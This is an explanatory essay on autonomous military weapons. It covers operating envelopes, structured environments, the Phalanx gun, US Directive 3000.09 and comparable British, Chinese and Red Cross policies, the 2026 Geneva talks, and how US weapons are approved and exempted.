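# Operating Envelopes and Structured Environments for Autonomous Military Systems

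## What an operating envelope is

An autonomous military system is a machine, such as a drone, an uncrewed boat or a ship's gun, that carries out part of its task without a person directing each step. Its operating envelope is the set of conditions in which it is meant to work: the place, the time of day, the weather, the kinds of target, the amount of clutter (objects a sensor could confuse with a target), the state of communications and the countermeasures an enemy may use. The term comes from aviation, where a flight envelope is the range of speeds, heights and loads in which an aircraft can fly safely.

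Civilian engineers already have a well-developed version of this idea. Makers of self-driving cars cannot show that a car is safe on every road in all weathers, so they write down the conditions in which they can. SAE International, which sets engineering standards for vehicles, calls this specification an operational design domain. It may restrict the car to certain places, hours, weather or types of road. Hawkins, in *Defining the operating environment*, guidance for the car industry from the University of York, traces the limits to two causes. A car may fail to understand its surroundings, for instance when low sun dazzles its cameras, or it may fail to act reliably, for instance when a wet road lengthens its stopping distance. The maker has to show that the car drives safely inside the domain, notices when the conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, perhaps by handing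 control back to the driver. Hawkins warns that no published checklist of conditions is guaranteed to be complete. Engineers may never test for an important condition if they leave it out of the specification.

### Three layers

It helps to distinguish a weapon's tested envelope from its approved envelope and its mission limits. The tested envelope is the set of conditions in which trials have shown how the weapon performs. The approved envelope is the set of missions, environments, targets and algorithms that an official approval covers. Mission limits are the narrower bounds of area, time and target that a commander sets for one use.

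The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) has rules for each of these three layers, though it does not use the same names. Weapons must go through realistic tests, including tests against adversaries who adapt. Some autonomous weapons also need approval from top Pentagon officials, known as a senior review. That approval no longer holds if the algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that they fall outside what the officials reviewed. On a single mission, the weapon must finish its attack within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, or else break off or ask the operator. A draft text from the UN talks on autonomous weapons has a similar list and provides for restrictions on scale, type of target, time, space and number of engagements (Human Rights Watch, 2026).

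Ideally the layers nest. Suppose an army tests an attack drone in a desert in clear daylight. Officials approve it for use against armoured vehicles in deserts by day, and a commander sends it into one valley for two hours. The mission's conditions all fall within the approved ones, which all fall within those tested. If the officials had written "open country" instead of "deserts", the approval would also have covered snowfields, where nobody had flown the drone. The directive requires commanders to use weapons consistently with both their testing and their approval, which is simple only when the two agree.

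### Which weapons count as autonomous

Ordinary military speech does not clearly distinguish between the words automatic, remote and autonomous. *Precision in Words, Precision in Warfare* (Annett, Bitterman and Giordano, 2026) separates them by how the machine works. An automatic system gives pre-programmed responses to defined inputs, a remote one needs a person to steer it from a distance, and an autonomous one interprets its surroundings and chooses among actions. The Department of Defense instead classifies weapons by who selects the target, regardless of how sophisticated the software is. A gun from 1980 that follows a few fixed rules can therefore count as an autonomous weapon, while a modern drone that relies heavily on machine learning may not.

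The directive's glossary defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This class includes operator-supervised autonomous weapon systems, whose operators can step in and stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. It may still perform tasks such as tracking targets, timing its shots or homing in by itself. Even a missile that finds its target after launch can qualify as semi-autonomous, provided that the crew's procedures make it as likely as possible that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on, so the missile's classification depends on an assumption about its surroundings.

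A specific target group is a discrete set of objects, such as one particular formation of enemy tanks. An operator who picks a formation has chosen certain vehicles in a certain place, and can ask whether they are lawful targets and what is near them. A model of tank is not a specific target group, because the operator has only given a description and the weapon selects the individual vehicles. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, explains that people define a target profile in advance and the weapon searches its area for objects that match. No person has considered the individual vehicle that the weapon then hits.

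The boundary is less firm than it looks in the glossary. Just Security's July 2026 analysis *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the hypothetical example of a drone swarm sent against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. When the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and it is unclear whether the drones may hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. The analysis also notes that one machine can fall into different categories depending on how people operate it. The Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, can reportedly carry out a whole attack by itself, yet in 2023 the company's chief executive described an operator making the final decision on each target.

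Much military autonomy falls outside the directive, which does not apply to unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities, mines or systems that are not weapons. A scout drone or a self-driving supply truck has an operating envelope in the engineering sense and can fail outside it, but it needs no approval under the directive.

Decision-support systems, software that recommends or ranks targets while a person decides whether to strike, also fall outside. Sari draws the distinction because an autonomous weapon applies force itself, whereas decision-support software informs a person's decision to apply it. Researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) found in 2025 that autonomous weapons act only in the phase of targeting in which forces carry out the mission, while decision support serves several phases, and that the two can blur in practice. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026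 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, goes further and argues that software which selects targets and commands drones should itself count as an autonomous weapon. Under the directive's test, this seems right for software that runs with no operator in the loop, which CSIS expects soon. The argument does not settle whether software counts as a weapon if a person reviews every recommendation for approval.

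These definitions may change. On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary with concerns about a rapid rewrite. The latest published version appears to be from January 2023.

### Structured environments

How much a machine can safely do by itself depends heavily on its environment. An environment is structured when it contains few kinds of object, little clutter and few civilians, targets have known signatures (the radar echo, heat or sound by which a sensor recognises them), communications are reliable, and the enemy does not adapt. Each of these conditions makes the machine's task easier. On the open sea, a fast object flying low and straight at a warship is very probably a missile, so a weapon can rely on speed and course instead of recognising the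 object. In a city street, a weapon would have to tell a fighter from a shopkeeper, and it could not do so by speed and course.

The history of these weapons fits this account. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems* (2022), a study by a coalition that campaigns against such weapons, notes that autonomous targeting began mostly at sea and in the air, the less complex domains, with landmines as the exception. The older systems were largely defensive and were often fixed in place beside their operator. SIPRI's *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017) found that at least 89 countries had automatic air defences, but it found only three models of robotic sentry gun, a weapon used mainly against people. Part of the gap exists because people are often too slow to stop a missile but usually have time to challenge an intruder. Differences in the weapons'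 surroundings probably explain much of the rest.

The structure of an environment also includes who is nearby when the weapon fires. Some tanks carry active protection systems, which detect an incoming rocket and destroy it just before impact. They recognise the rocket by its speed and trajectory, much as a naval gun recognises a missile. The greater difficulty is that many of these systems fire explosive charges, and the tank's own infantry or civilians may be close by. SIPRI reported in 2017 that the United States had pioneered these systems but had never formally fielded one, apparently in part because of the danger to bystanders and friendly troops.

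### A worked example: the ship's automatic gun

The Phalanx, in service with the US Navy since 1980, is a six-barrelled 20 mm gun with its own radar. It is a warship's last defence against missiles that have got past its other defences. Kunstmann (2025), in *Close-in Weapons Systems*, an article for the Navy, writes that the gun is automated because it has to respond faster than a human can. Its tracking radar takes over a target at about 8 kilometres, and the gun opens fire at about 2 kilometres. A missile flying at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, covers 8 kilometres in 27 seconds and the last 2 in less than 7.

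Four properties of an object decide whether the gun may fire at it:

- Sector. The mount turns about 150 degrees to either side of its centreline, which leaves an arc of some 60 degrees that it cannot cover.
- Range. The object must be near enough to hit, and its distance from the ship must be shrinking. The computer discards anything that is moving away.
- Approach angle. The computer projects the object's path forward and checks whether it would hit the ship.
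- Speed. The object must be moving faster than a set minimum and slower than a set maximum. The crew can adjust both.

The last three correspond to the questions that SIPRI lists for the gun's control system. None of the four identifies the object, so an aircraft that flew at the ship within the speed limits would pass them all. Some air-defence systems also carry equipment that sends a radio query to an approaching aircraft, but it can positively identify only friends, and close-in guns seldom have it. Crews of air-defence systems therefore generally enter the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft, which the system uses to mark out zones where it is safe to fire. The gun thus depends partly on structure that people create and have to keep up to date.

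The gun's tested envelope began with trials in the 1970s. According to NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, the Navy put a prototype aboard the USS King in 1973 and another aboard a retired destroyer. It fired several kinds of missile at the destroyer, and the gun shot down all of them. The destroyer trial is good evidence of how the gun performs against those missiles over open water, but it provides almost no evidence about small boats, against which the early gun was weak. A 1999 version added an infrared camera for surface targets, so it needed separate evidence. The original gun was completely autonomous, and the Navy later integrated it into ships' wider combat systems, according to the National Research Council's *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001).

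The Phalanx's approved envelope is narrower than what the gun can physically do. Directive 3000.09 exempts a weapon from the senior review if an operator supervises it, if it defends a crewed ship or a staffed base against sudden or massed attack, and if it selects and engages objects and not people. A Phalanx guarding its own ship qualifies, but the same gun set to select people by itself would not, even if its mechanism were unchanged. The exemption can also cover the land version, which the military uses against rockets and mortar shells, when it defends a staffed base. But trials at sea are weak evidence of how a gun will perform beside a town, where the risk of hitting the wrong thing is higher, as SIPRI notes of air defences in general. The envelope tested at sea therefore does not carry over to land, which is why the directive's testing rules apply even to exempt weapons.

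Within these bounds the captain sets the mission limits. The gun can fire automatically under supervision or recommend a shot and wait for approval. SIPRI assumes that supervised automatic fire is the norm for last-ditch guns, though it found little public information about navies' actual rules. The captain can also change the limits on target speed. In a strait full of light aircraft, the captain might raise the minimum speed so that the gun ignores them, but it would then also ignore a slow attack drone.

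### An enemy who studies the envelope

An opponent can exploit a choice like that. The comparison with self-driving cars stops working here, because the rain that makes a car's cameras fail is not deliberate. An enemy who learns that a gun disregards slow objects can send slow objects, and can also jam the radar, feed it false signals or surround the real missile with decoys. The Department of Defense counts all of these as causes of failure and includes the expected countermeasures in what a senior review approves, but an enemy may use countermeasures that nobody expected.

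The same problem affects testing. A carmaker can record how often its vehicles encounter fog or toll booths and reasonably assume that next year will be similar. Military testers cannot sample tactics that an enemy has yet to devise, so conditions in war tend to diverge from test conditions, a form of what engineers call distribution shift.

A weapon may also have no safe state to fall back on, whereas a car in trouble can usually slow down and stop. The directive's equivalent is to break off or ask the operator, which suits a drone searching for tanks. But a ship's gun that breaks off when a missile is seven seconds away leaves the ship undefended. The Pentagon acknowledges this by defining minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission.

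Civilian engineers publish sample design domains for others to criticise. Militaries have good reason not to, since a precise account of where a weapon stops working would help an enemy defeat it. Outsiders can often read the policy that governs an envelope but can seldom see the envelope. SIPRI found, for example, that the rules active protection systems use to rank targets are classified.

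## How military policies define human judgement over force

Published policy on autonomous weapons is largely about the people who use them. The main rule of the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 is that the design of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must let both commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase dates from the first version of 2012 and remained in the January 2023 revision, which an official quoted in ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) called "a clarification, not a major change".

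The sentence is a design rule that requires the military to build weapons that allow for human judgement. A separate paragraph requires the people who authorise, direct or operate a weapon to use appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement (the orders that govern when forces may fire).

The rule names commanders as well as operators, so the judgement can come from an officer who plans a mission hours before launch, even if nobody is watching a screen when the weapon fires. The criteria for the senior review support this reading. Before a weapon enters formal development, the reviewers must check that its design allows appropriate judgement "in the envisioned planning and employment processes for the weapon".

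### What the directive attaches to the phrase

On its own, the phrase is hard for an engineer to apply, but the directive adds requirements that are easier to check. The controls must show which actions the operator must perform and which the weapon will perform by itself. They must also show the weapon's status and give trained operators clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The relevant staff must be able to understand and audit the technology and its data sources.

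The armed services must certify that operators have learned the weapon's capabilities and the tactics for using it. They must also review the training periodically, so that operators and commanders understand how the autonomy works and the conditions in which it fails, including enemy interference. A commander who does not know that a drone confuses tractors with armoured vehicles cannot soundly decide whether to launch it over farmland, even with plenty of time to think.

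The directive's limits on time and area matter because the commander of an autonomous weapon approves a set of possible attacks without knowing which of them will happen. A commander who sends a drone to search 4 square kilometres for 20 minutes can check recent images of the whole area and judge what the drone might hit. If the same drone searches 400 square kilometres for 12 hours, people and vehicles will come and go, and the commander's information will be out of date for most of the flight.

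The wording around the phrase changed in 2023. The 2012 version limited engagements only in time, and the revision added limits on geographic area and other environmental and operational constraints. It also changed the definition of an unintended engagement. The Federation of American Scientists reported that the 2012 definition covered force "resulting in damage" to people or objects that human operators had not meant to target. The current definition does not require damage, so a shot at the wrong aircraft counts even if it misses. It also refers to what commanders or operators intended, which again places some of the judgement higher up the chain of command.

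The 2023 text drops a safeguard from the 2012 version, which required that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform must not, if it lost communications, start selecting targets that no authorised person had chosen. The practical difference may be small, because a drone built to select its own targets after losing its link would count as an autonomous weapon and would normally need the senior review. But the 2023 text leaves that behaviour to a decision about each weapon instead of ruling it out for a whole class.

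### Why "appropriate" has no fixed level

The fullest official explanation of the phrase is in papers that the United States submitted to the UN talks on autonomous weapons. States hold these talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. *Human-Machine Interaction* (2018), one of the US papers, explains that no single level of human judgement suits every context. The right level can vary with the weapon, the domain and type of warfare, the operational situation, and even the function within a weapon. A computer may do some jobs, such as aiming at an incoming missile, better than a person.

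The paper also distinguishes judgement from control. An operator with full manual control of a weapon would exercise hardly any judgement if they pressed the button by reflex whenever the machine recommended a strike. Conversely, a captain who checks that no friendly or civilian aircraft are nearby, sets the speed limits and switches the Phalanx gun to automatic has made a considered decision about force, even though the gun then selects which missile to fire at and when.

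The Congressional Research Service, which briefs the US Congress, interprets the policy in the same way. It explains in its primer on autonomous weapons that the directive requires broad human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why the military uses a weapon, but does not require manual control of it.

If "appropriate" depends on context, the structure of the environment ought to affect it greatly. On the open sea, a captain can foresee nearly everything the gun might engage, so one decision can reasonably cover several shots. In a city, the same decision would allow many more possible mistakes, and a commander would need closer supervision, tighter limits or a different weapon to foresee the result as well. The US paper allows for this variation but does not specify how much clutter, or how many civilians, should lead a commander to ask for a person's approval of each target.

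### The supposed rule about a human in the loop

A human "in the loop" approves each engagement before it happens, while one "on the loop" supervises the weapon and can stop it. Directive 3000.09 does not require a human in the loop or use the expression, although commentators often write that American policy requires one. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026), for example, refers to "human-in-the-loop requirements" for lethal systems.

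The directive's structure is hard to reconcile with a rule that a person must approve every engagement. It sets out how officials may approve autonomous weapons, and such a rule would leave them with none to approve. The directive does not always require human supervision either. An unsupervised lethal weapon must go through the senior review, but the reviewers may approve it.

The confusion is understandable, because many drones and missiles count as semi-autonomous, and a person does choose their targets. But that human choice is a condition for being classed as semi-autonomous, and a military that wants to remove it can seek approval for an autonomous version.

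The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review used the stricter wording, committing the United States to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to the president's decisions on starting or ending the use of nuclear weapons. The 2023 directive came out a few months later without that requirement, so the omission was probably deliberate. Michael Horowitz, who led the Pentagon office responsible for the 2023 revision, made the same correction in a 2025 article for the defence policy website War on the Rocks.

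### Whether the phrase is too vague to bind anyone

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, objects that the directive never defines an appropriate level of judgement. A military could describe almost any arrangement as appropriate, including one in which a person only launched the weapon. The organisation wants states to require "meaningful human control" instead, which it considers a stronger requirement than judgement because a person may form a judgement without having the power to act on it.

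Defenders of the American approach reply that a fixed level would fit few real weapons. Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, examined the campaigners' own term with Horowitz in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015). They took existing weapons as their starting point. Soldiers have long fired weapons that they could not steer or recall, and crews already let defensive guns fire automatically, so a standard that demanded continuous control would condemn weapons that few people consider unacceptable. Scharre and Horowitz suggested three elements of meaningful control:

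- The people using the weapon make informed and conscious decisions.
- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to judge whether the attack is lawful.
- Designers have tested the weapon, and its operators have the training to control it effectively.

None of these requires a person to approve each shot. The last closely resembles what the directive already requires, and the first two are about as open to interpretation as "appropriate". Replacing "judgement" with "control" therefore leaves the standard vague, since "meaningful" also needs a definition.

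Still, the critics are right about the phrase itself. In the earlier example of a drone that hunts vehicles over 400 square kilometres for 12 hours, the directive does not settle whether the commander who launches it has exercised enough judgement. The attached requirements rule out some systems, such as a drone that cannot break off at the edge of its area or one whose operators have had no training. But they set no maximum area or duration, and they do not exclude any type of target. Officials decide these matters case by case, generally in private, so outsiders cannot learn from past decisions what is permitted.

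The rule also has limited legal force, because a directive binds the department that issued it, and that department can rewrite it. The waiver for urgent military need covers the senior review but not the requirement for human judgement. After a waiver, the requirement would still apply, but top officials would not have checked compliance with it as they normally do.

American lawyers would add that the law of war applies regardless of the policy. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* makes people, rather than weapons, responsible for distinguishing civilians from fighters and avoiding disproportionate harm. A commander who launches a weapon without knowing what it is likely to hit may break the law even if the policy permits the weapon. This answers part of the criticism, but the difficulty then becomes deciding how much a commander has to know.

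### British and Chinese wording

Britain's Ministry of Defence uses similar wording in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), which requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The ministry is more explicit than the Pentagon about what this can mean. People may supervise the weapon in real time or exercise control by setting its operational parameters beforehand. The ministry warns that real-time supervision could sometimes be an unnecessary constraint, and gives the example of a ship under attack from hypersonic missiles, whose defences may have to open fire faster than a person could react.

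British policy thus accepts mission limits as a form of human involvement, so the degree of human control depends on how restrictive those limits are. An operator who restricts a weapon to one kind of radar in an empty valley controls most of what it can do, while one who enters a large rectangle on a map controls much less. The policy counts both as setting parameters and gives no minimum. In *Proceed with Caution* (2023), a House of Lords committee urged the government to adopt an operational definition of autonomous weapons, partly so that Britain could make clearer policy about them, but the government declined.

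China's position sounds stricter because it includes a category of weapons that states should prohibit. In a 2022 working paper for the UN talks, China listed five characteristics of "unacceptable" autonomous weapons: they are lethal; no person intervenes or has control at any point during their task; nobody can stop them once they have started; they kill regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets; and they learn from their surroundings in ways that extend their abilities beyond what people expected.

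A weapon appears to need all five characteristics to fall into this category. Few armed forces would want such a weapon, because the law of war already forbids weapons that kill indiscriminately and commanders have little use for one that nobody can switch off. A drone that selected and attacked its own targets would fall outside the category if its operators could recall it. China classes even highly autonomous weapons as acceptable if they remain under human control, can be suspended at any time and comply with the law of war. The ban would therefore prohibit very little that a modern military is likely to build.

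Unlike the American directive, the Chinese test requires that people be able to suspend every autonomous weapon at any time. A drone that flew beyond radio range but followed its programmed limits could therefore fail the Chinese test while complying with the directive. It is unclear how strictly China would apply this test, since it comes from a working paper for a diplomatic meeting, which is weaker evidence of military practice than an internal order.

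### The Red Cross proposal

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which has a special role in promoting the law of war, wants states to adopt binding limits on autonomous weapons. Its 2021 position starts from the premise that users do not know exactly what such a weapon will strike, when or where. The Red Cross recommends banning weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, as well as autonomous weapons that target people.

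For all other autonomous weapons it proposes restrictions on how states design and use them:

- Targets. States could allow only objects that are military by nature, such as a tank or an air-defence radar. A lorry or a building may become a lawful target because soldiers are using it, but a sensor cannot easily recognise that from its shape.
- Duration, area and scale. These should be small enough for a person to exercise judgement and control over a specific attack.
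- Situation. States could confine the weapons to places where no civilians or civilian objects are present.
- Supervision. People should be able to intervene in time and deactivate the weapon.

These limits would in effect turn a structured environment into a legal requirement. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison, Goussac and Peldán Carlsson, 2020), a joint study by SIPRI and the Red Cross, had provided a basis for them. It grouped the means of human control under the weapon's parameters of use, its environment, and the interaction between people and machine. A military can use one type of control to make up for weakness in another. If a drone will be out of contact, its commander can narrow the list of targets and shorten the flight. If the weapon's target profile is broad, the commander can keep civilians out of the area or choose an area that has none.

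The substitution has limits. A short flight reduces the chance that a school bus will enter the area, but it does not help a sensor recognise one that does. Warning signs and barriers can keep people away from a fixed installation, but an attacking force seldom controls who is on the other side of the front.

### Using autonomous weapons near civilians

The four policies differ most over whether forces may use an autonomous weapon where civilians are present. None requires a person to approve each target.

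| Policy | What it would rule out | Use where civilians are present |
|---|---|---|
| US directive (2023) | No category of autonomous weapon, but some need a senior review | Possible if the design and planned use account for risks to non-targets |
| British policy (2022) | Weapons without context-appropriate human involvement | No separate ban; the law of war applies |
| Chinese paper (2022) | Lethal weapons that nobody controls or can stop, that kill indiscriminately and that evolve beyond expectations | No separate ban; the law of war applies |
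| Red Cross proposal (2021) | Unpredictable weapons and those that target people | Restrict use to situations without civilians |

A hypothetical drone homes in on the signals of air-defence radars. Its commander sends it to search an area of 100 square kilometres for one hour, and its operators can recall it. If the area is desert, all four policies could accept the mission, because an air-defence radar is military by nature, the limits on area and time are fairly narrow, and a person can intervene.

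Now suppose the area contains a village and the enemy has parked a radar beside its clinic. The drone recognises the radar correctly but has no information about the clinic. Under the Red Cross proposal, the commander should not send it there. The American and British policies leave the decision to the commander, who has to consider before launch whether a radar might be near civilians and how much damage the warhead would do. China's criteria would not make the drone unacceptable either, because people can stop it.

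If the drone instead looked for armed men, the Red Cross would prohibit it even in the desert. The American directive would not forbid it outright but would require a senior review, since the exemptions for supervised defensive weapons cover only those that target objects.

There are serious arguments against banning autonomous weapons from all areas where civilians are present. In another 2018 paper for the UN talks, the United States argued that autonomous functions can reduce civilian harm, for example by making weapons more accurate. If an autonomous weapon hit fewer bystanders than the artillery an army would otherwise use, a ban could lead to more deaths. Fighters could also shelter in towns, knowing that these weapons could not be used there. And a strict rule might prohibit defensive guns, such as the land version of the Phalanx, on bases near civilians.

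The first of these arguments depends on evidence about performance. A weapon's accuracy against tanks on a test range does not show that it would avoid hitting bystanders in a street, and the comparison with artillery has to use the conditions in which the army would fight. The argument about defensive guns is easier to answer, because a rule could treat intercepting rockets separately from attacking ground targets. For offensive weapons, a presumption against use near civilians seems sensible until testers have shown how the weapon behaves there. American policy could reach the same result through its testing requirements, but only if reviewers insist on tests in such surroundings.

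### What states agreed in Geneva

In 2019, states at the UN talks endorsed the principle that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. The expert group's 2023 report also listed limits on targets, duration, area and scale among the ways to keep weapons within the law. The Red Cross uses similar categories. The group works by consensus, so the United States, Russia and China all accepted the list, but they did not accept a treaty that would specify how narrow the limits must be.

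In November 2026 the treaty's member states met in Geneva for a review conference, where they could have opened negotiations on such a text. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a newsletter report that plainly favours a treaty, gives the fullest account of the bargaining. A clear majority at first backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. About a dozen states wanted to finish within one year.

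By Thursday evening delegates had put all the operative parts of the proposal in square brackets, which mark wording that states have not agreed on. They had also added "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday the chair's screen showed a "framework protocol", a term that, according to Løvold, hardly anyone could explain. Supporters of a treaty then made a series of concessions overnight. They first accepted an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that states would presume to be a protocol, and then gave up that presumption too.

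At about 2:00 a.m. on Saturday, the draft still proposed to negotiate an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate". By 3:30 a.m. both had been removed, and the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose content and legal status remain open. The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026) that experts have two years to draw up the instrument.

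JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) likewise attributes the weak result to American and Russian opposition. The talks were private and the account of Russia's objections is partly second-hand, but the adopted wording is clear enough. Because the new process also needs consensus, any state can block a binding rule. For now, how much human judgement is required depends on each state's own policy and how it interprets the existing law of war.

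### The American rewrite

American policy is under revision. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) allowed 90 days for the update of Directive 3000.09, and that period ended on September 3. No new version appears to be public as of early December, so the 2023 text is the latest whose wording on human judgement outsiders can check. The Pentagon may have finished a new version without releasing it.

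The memorandum leaves the phrase on human judgement in place without repeating it. It mentions "appropriate human oversight" once, in claiming that America's competitors have little regard for such oversight. For the directive's update, it calls for "deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command and operational authorities". It defines the chain of command as a succession of individuals, so people keep their authority over the machines. But a weapon that follows an order can respect that chain even if the person who gave the order had little idea what the weapon would hit.

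The White House also requires AI systems to be steerable and controllable. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system and intervene to correct it. Both would help a commander, and controllability comes close to the British idea of real-time supervision, but neither covers the decision about whether force is justified. If the Pentagon replaced human judgement with these terms, the directive would put more weight on correcting a weapon's behaviour and less on deciding whether to use it.

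The memorandum also defines robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". This is a reasonable aim for engineers, because a weapon whose performance declines gradually is safer than one that fails suddenly, but robustness would be a poor reason to approve wider use. For it to serve as a safety margin, a revised directive would need to continue to make use depend on testing and approval.

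The memorandum also directs the government to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that the armed forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. A manufacturer could therefore probably not keep a switch to stop a weapon when a unit uses it outside the conditions it was tested in, and the military would have to enforce the operating envelope.

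Commentators disagree about how much the memorandum will change. Small Wars Journal describes it as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. One expert told Breaking Defense that there was "a lot more continuity here than change" and noted that the Pentagon had already announced an update of the directive. Shanahan, a veteran of Pentagon policy debates, told the same outlet that 90 days would be enough only for modest changes. The memorandum's text can support either view, because the same section directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and requires rigorous testing.

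Senator Gallego asked the Pentagon how it would limit the risks. His letter, which DefenseScoop (2026) first reported, asks about any revision that speeds up fielding, compresses testing or "curtails the ability of commanders and operators to exercise human judgement". Gallego was right to treat these together, because an update could keep the phrase about human judgement word for word and still weaken it by shortening the tests from which commanders learn what a weapon will do. Congress may also write the phrase into law. A Senate defence bill would require appropriate human judgement when the military uses AI to plan attacks, but it does not explain what this would involve, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

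In June 2026 Bloomberg reported, from internal documents, that the Pentagon had also revised its targeting doctrine and expected AI to play a larger role in choosing targets. The doctrine does not appear to be public. A summary by the Russian news site Life.ru, *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026), has a headline about the Pentagon entrusting target selection to AI, but this is weak evidence of what the doctrine permits. A larger role could mean software that ranks targets for an officer to approve, or weapons that select targets themselves. Directive 3000.09 would govern the weapons but not the ranking software, so a change in doctrine could reduce people's role in targeting without any change to the directive.

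## How weapons are approved and what happens outside the approved envelope

An autonomous weapon that needs senior review under Directive 3000.09 must pass it before formal development and again before it reaches troops. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) still cited the directive's 2023 text as the current rule in late September.

Wood and Hamilton distinguish the senior review from legal review and testing. In a legal review, lawyers decide whether forces could lawfully use a weapon. The United States has carried out these reviews as a matter of policy since 1974. Testing establishes what the weapon can do and where it fails. In the senior review, officials use evidence from both to decide whether the weapon satisfies the Pentagon's policy on autonomy.

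### Two rounds of approval

The armed service that wants a weapon first has to work out whether the weapon needs the review. This used to cause confusion, and Horowitz recalled in War on the Rocks that many people inside the Pentagon believed autonomous weapons were prohibited. At the launch of the 2023 revision, he told reporters, including Breaking Defense (2023), that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". The revision added a full-page flowchart of yes-or-no questions to help officials decide whether a weapon needs the review. It also created a working group of policy, legal, testing and military staff, who advise a service on this question if asked.

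If it does, the service submits the weapon to three officials before formal development: the under secretaries of defense for policy and for research and engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior American officer. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, who oversees the purchase and upkeep of weapons, replaces the one for research and engineering. All three must approve, so any one of them can stop the weapon. The Department of Defense gives each group a list of things to verify:

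| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise it | Demonstrations have shown that the weapon, its controls and the training allow it |
| Time and area | The weapon's design keeps attacks within set limits, or else it ends the attack or asks the operator | No separate item |
| Risk to non-targets | The design and planned use account for it | No separate item |
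| Safety and security | The design reduces the probability and consequences of failure | The protections are in place, and staff monitor changes in environment, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Tests have assessed performance in realistic conditions, and engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour |
| Training and controls | No separate item | Operators have adequate training and clear controls |
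| AI ethics | Plans exist to follow the Pentagon's principles | Use of the weapon will follow them |
| Law | Lawyers have finished a preliminary review | Lawyers have finished the full review |

The first group mostly judges designs and plans, while the second judges results. For large programmes, formal development begins at Milestone B, the decision to start full engineering work. For smaller programmes, it begins after a preliminary design review. Engineers can therefore build a prototype and fly it on a test range before any senior official has considered it, but they need senior review before sending it into combat. This is because fielding means any operational use, even of a prototype.

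The second list leaves out two important items: the limits on time and area, and the risk to non-targets. The directive's general testing rules still require evidence that a weapon keeps to its limits, so the second group will often see that evidence. But the omission could matter for weapons that the Pentagon buys ready-made. The directive requires both rounds of review for a weapon that the department develops and then fields, which implies that a finished drone from a foreign manufacturer needs only the second. Senior officials could then approve the drone without having to check specifically what it might hit by mistake.

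### Weapons that skip the review

Five kinds of weapon are exempt:

- Semi-autonomous weapons that have no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously.
- Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend staffed bases against sudden or massed attack.
- Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend crewed ships, aircraft or vehicles against such attacks.
- Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels on operations.
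- Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel.

The supervised defensive weapons may select only materiel, meaning equipment and not people. People can still get hurt, since a helicopter counts as materiel but has a crew.

Most of these exemptions describe structured situations. A gun that defends a base or a ship protects a known place, so it can identify threats by their speed and course, as the Phalanx does, and never has to distinguish a fighter from a civilian on foot. With a semi-autonomous weapon, the operator provides much of the structure by choosing the target. The jamming exemption limits the harm rather than the surroundings, and it does not require supervision. A jammer that mistakes a civilian transmitter for a military one will seldom kill anybody directly, though it could disrupt air traffic.

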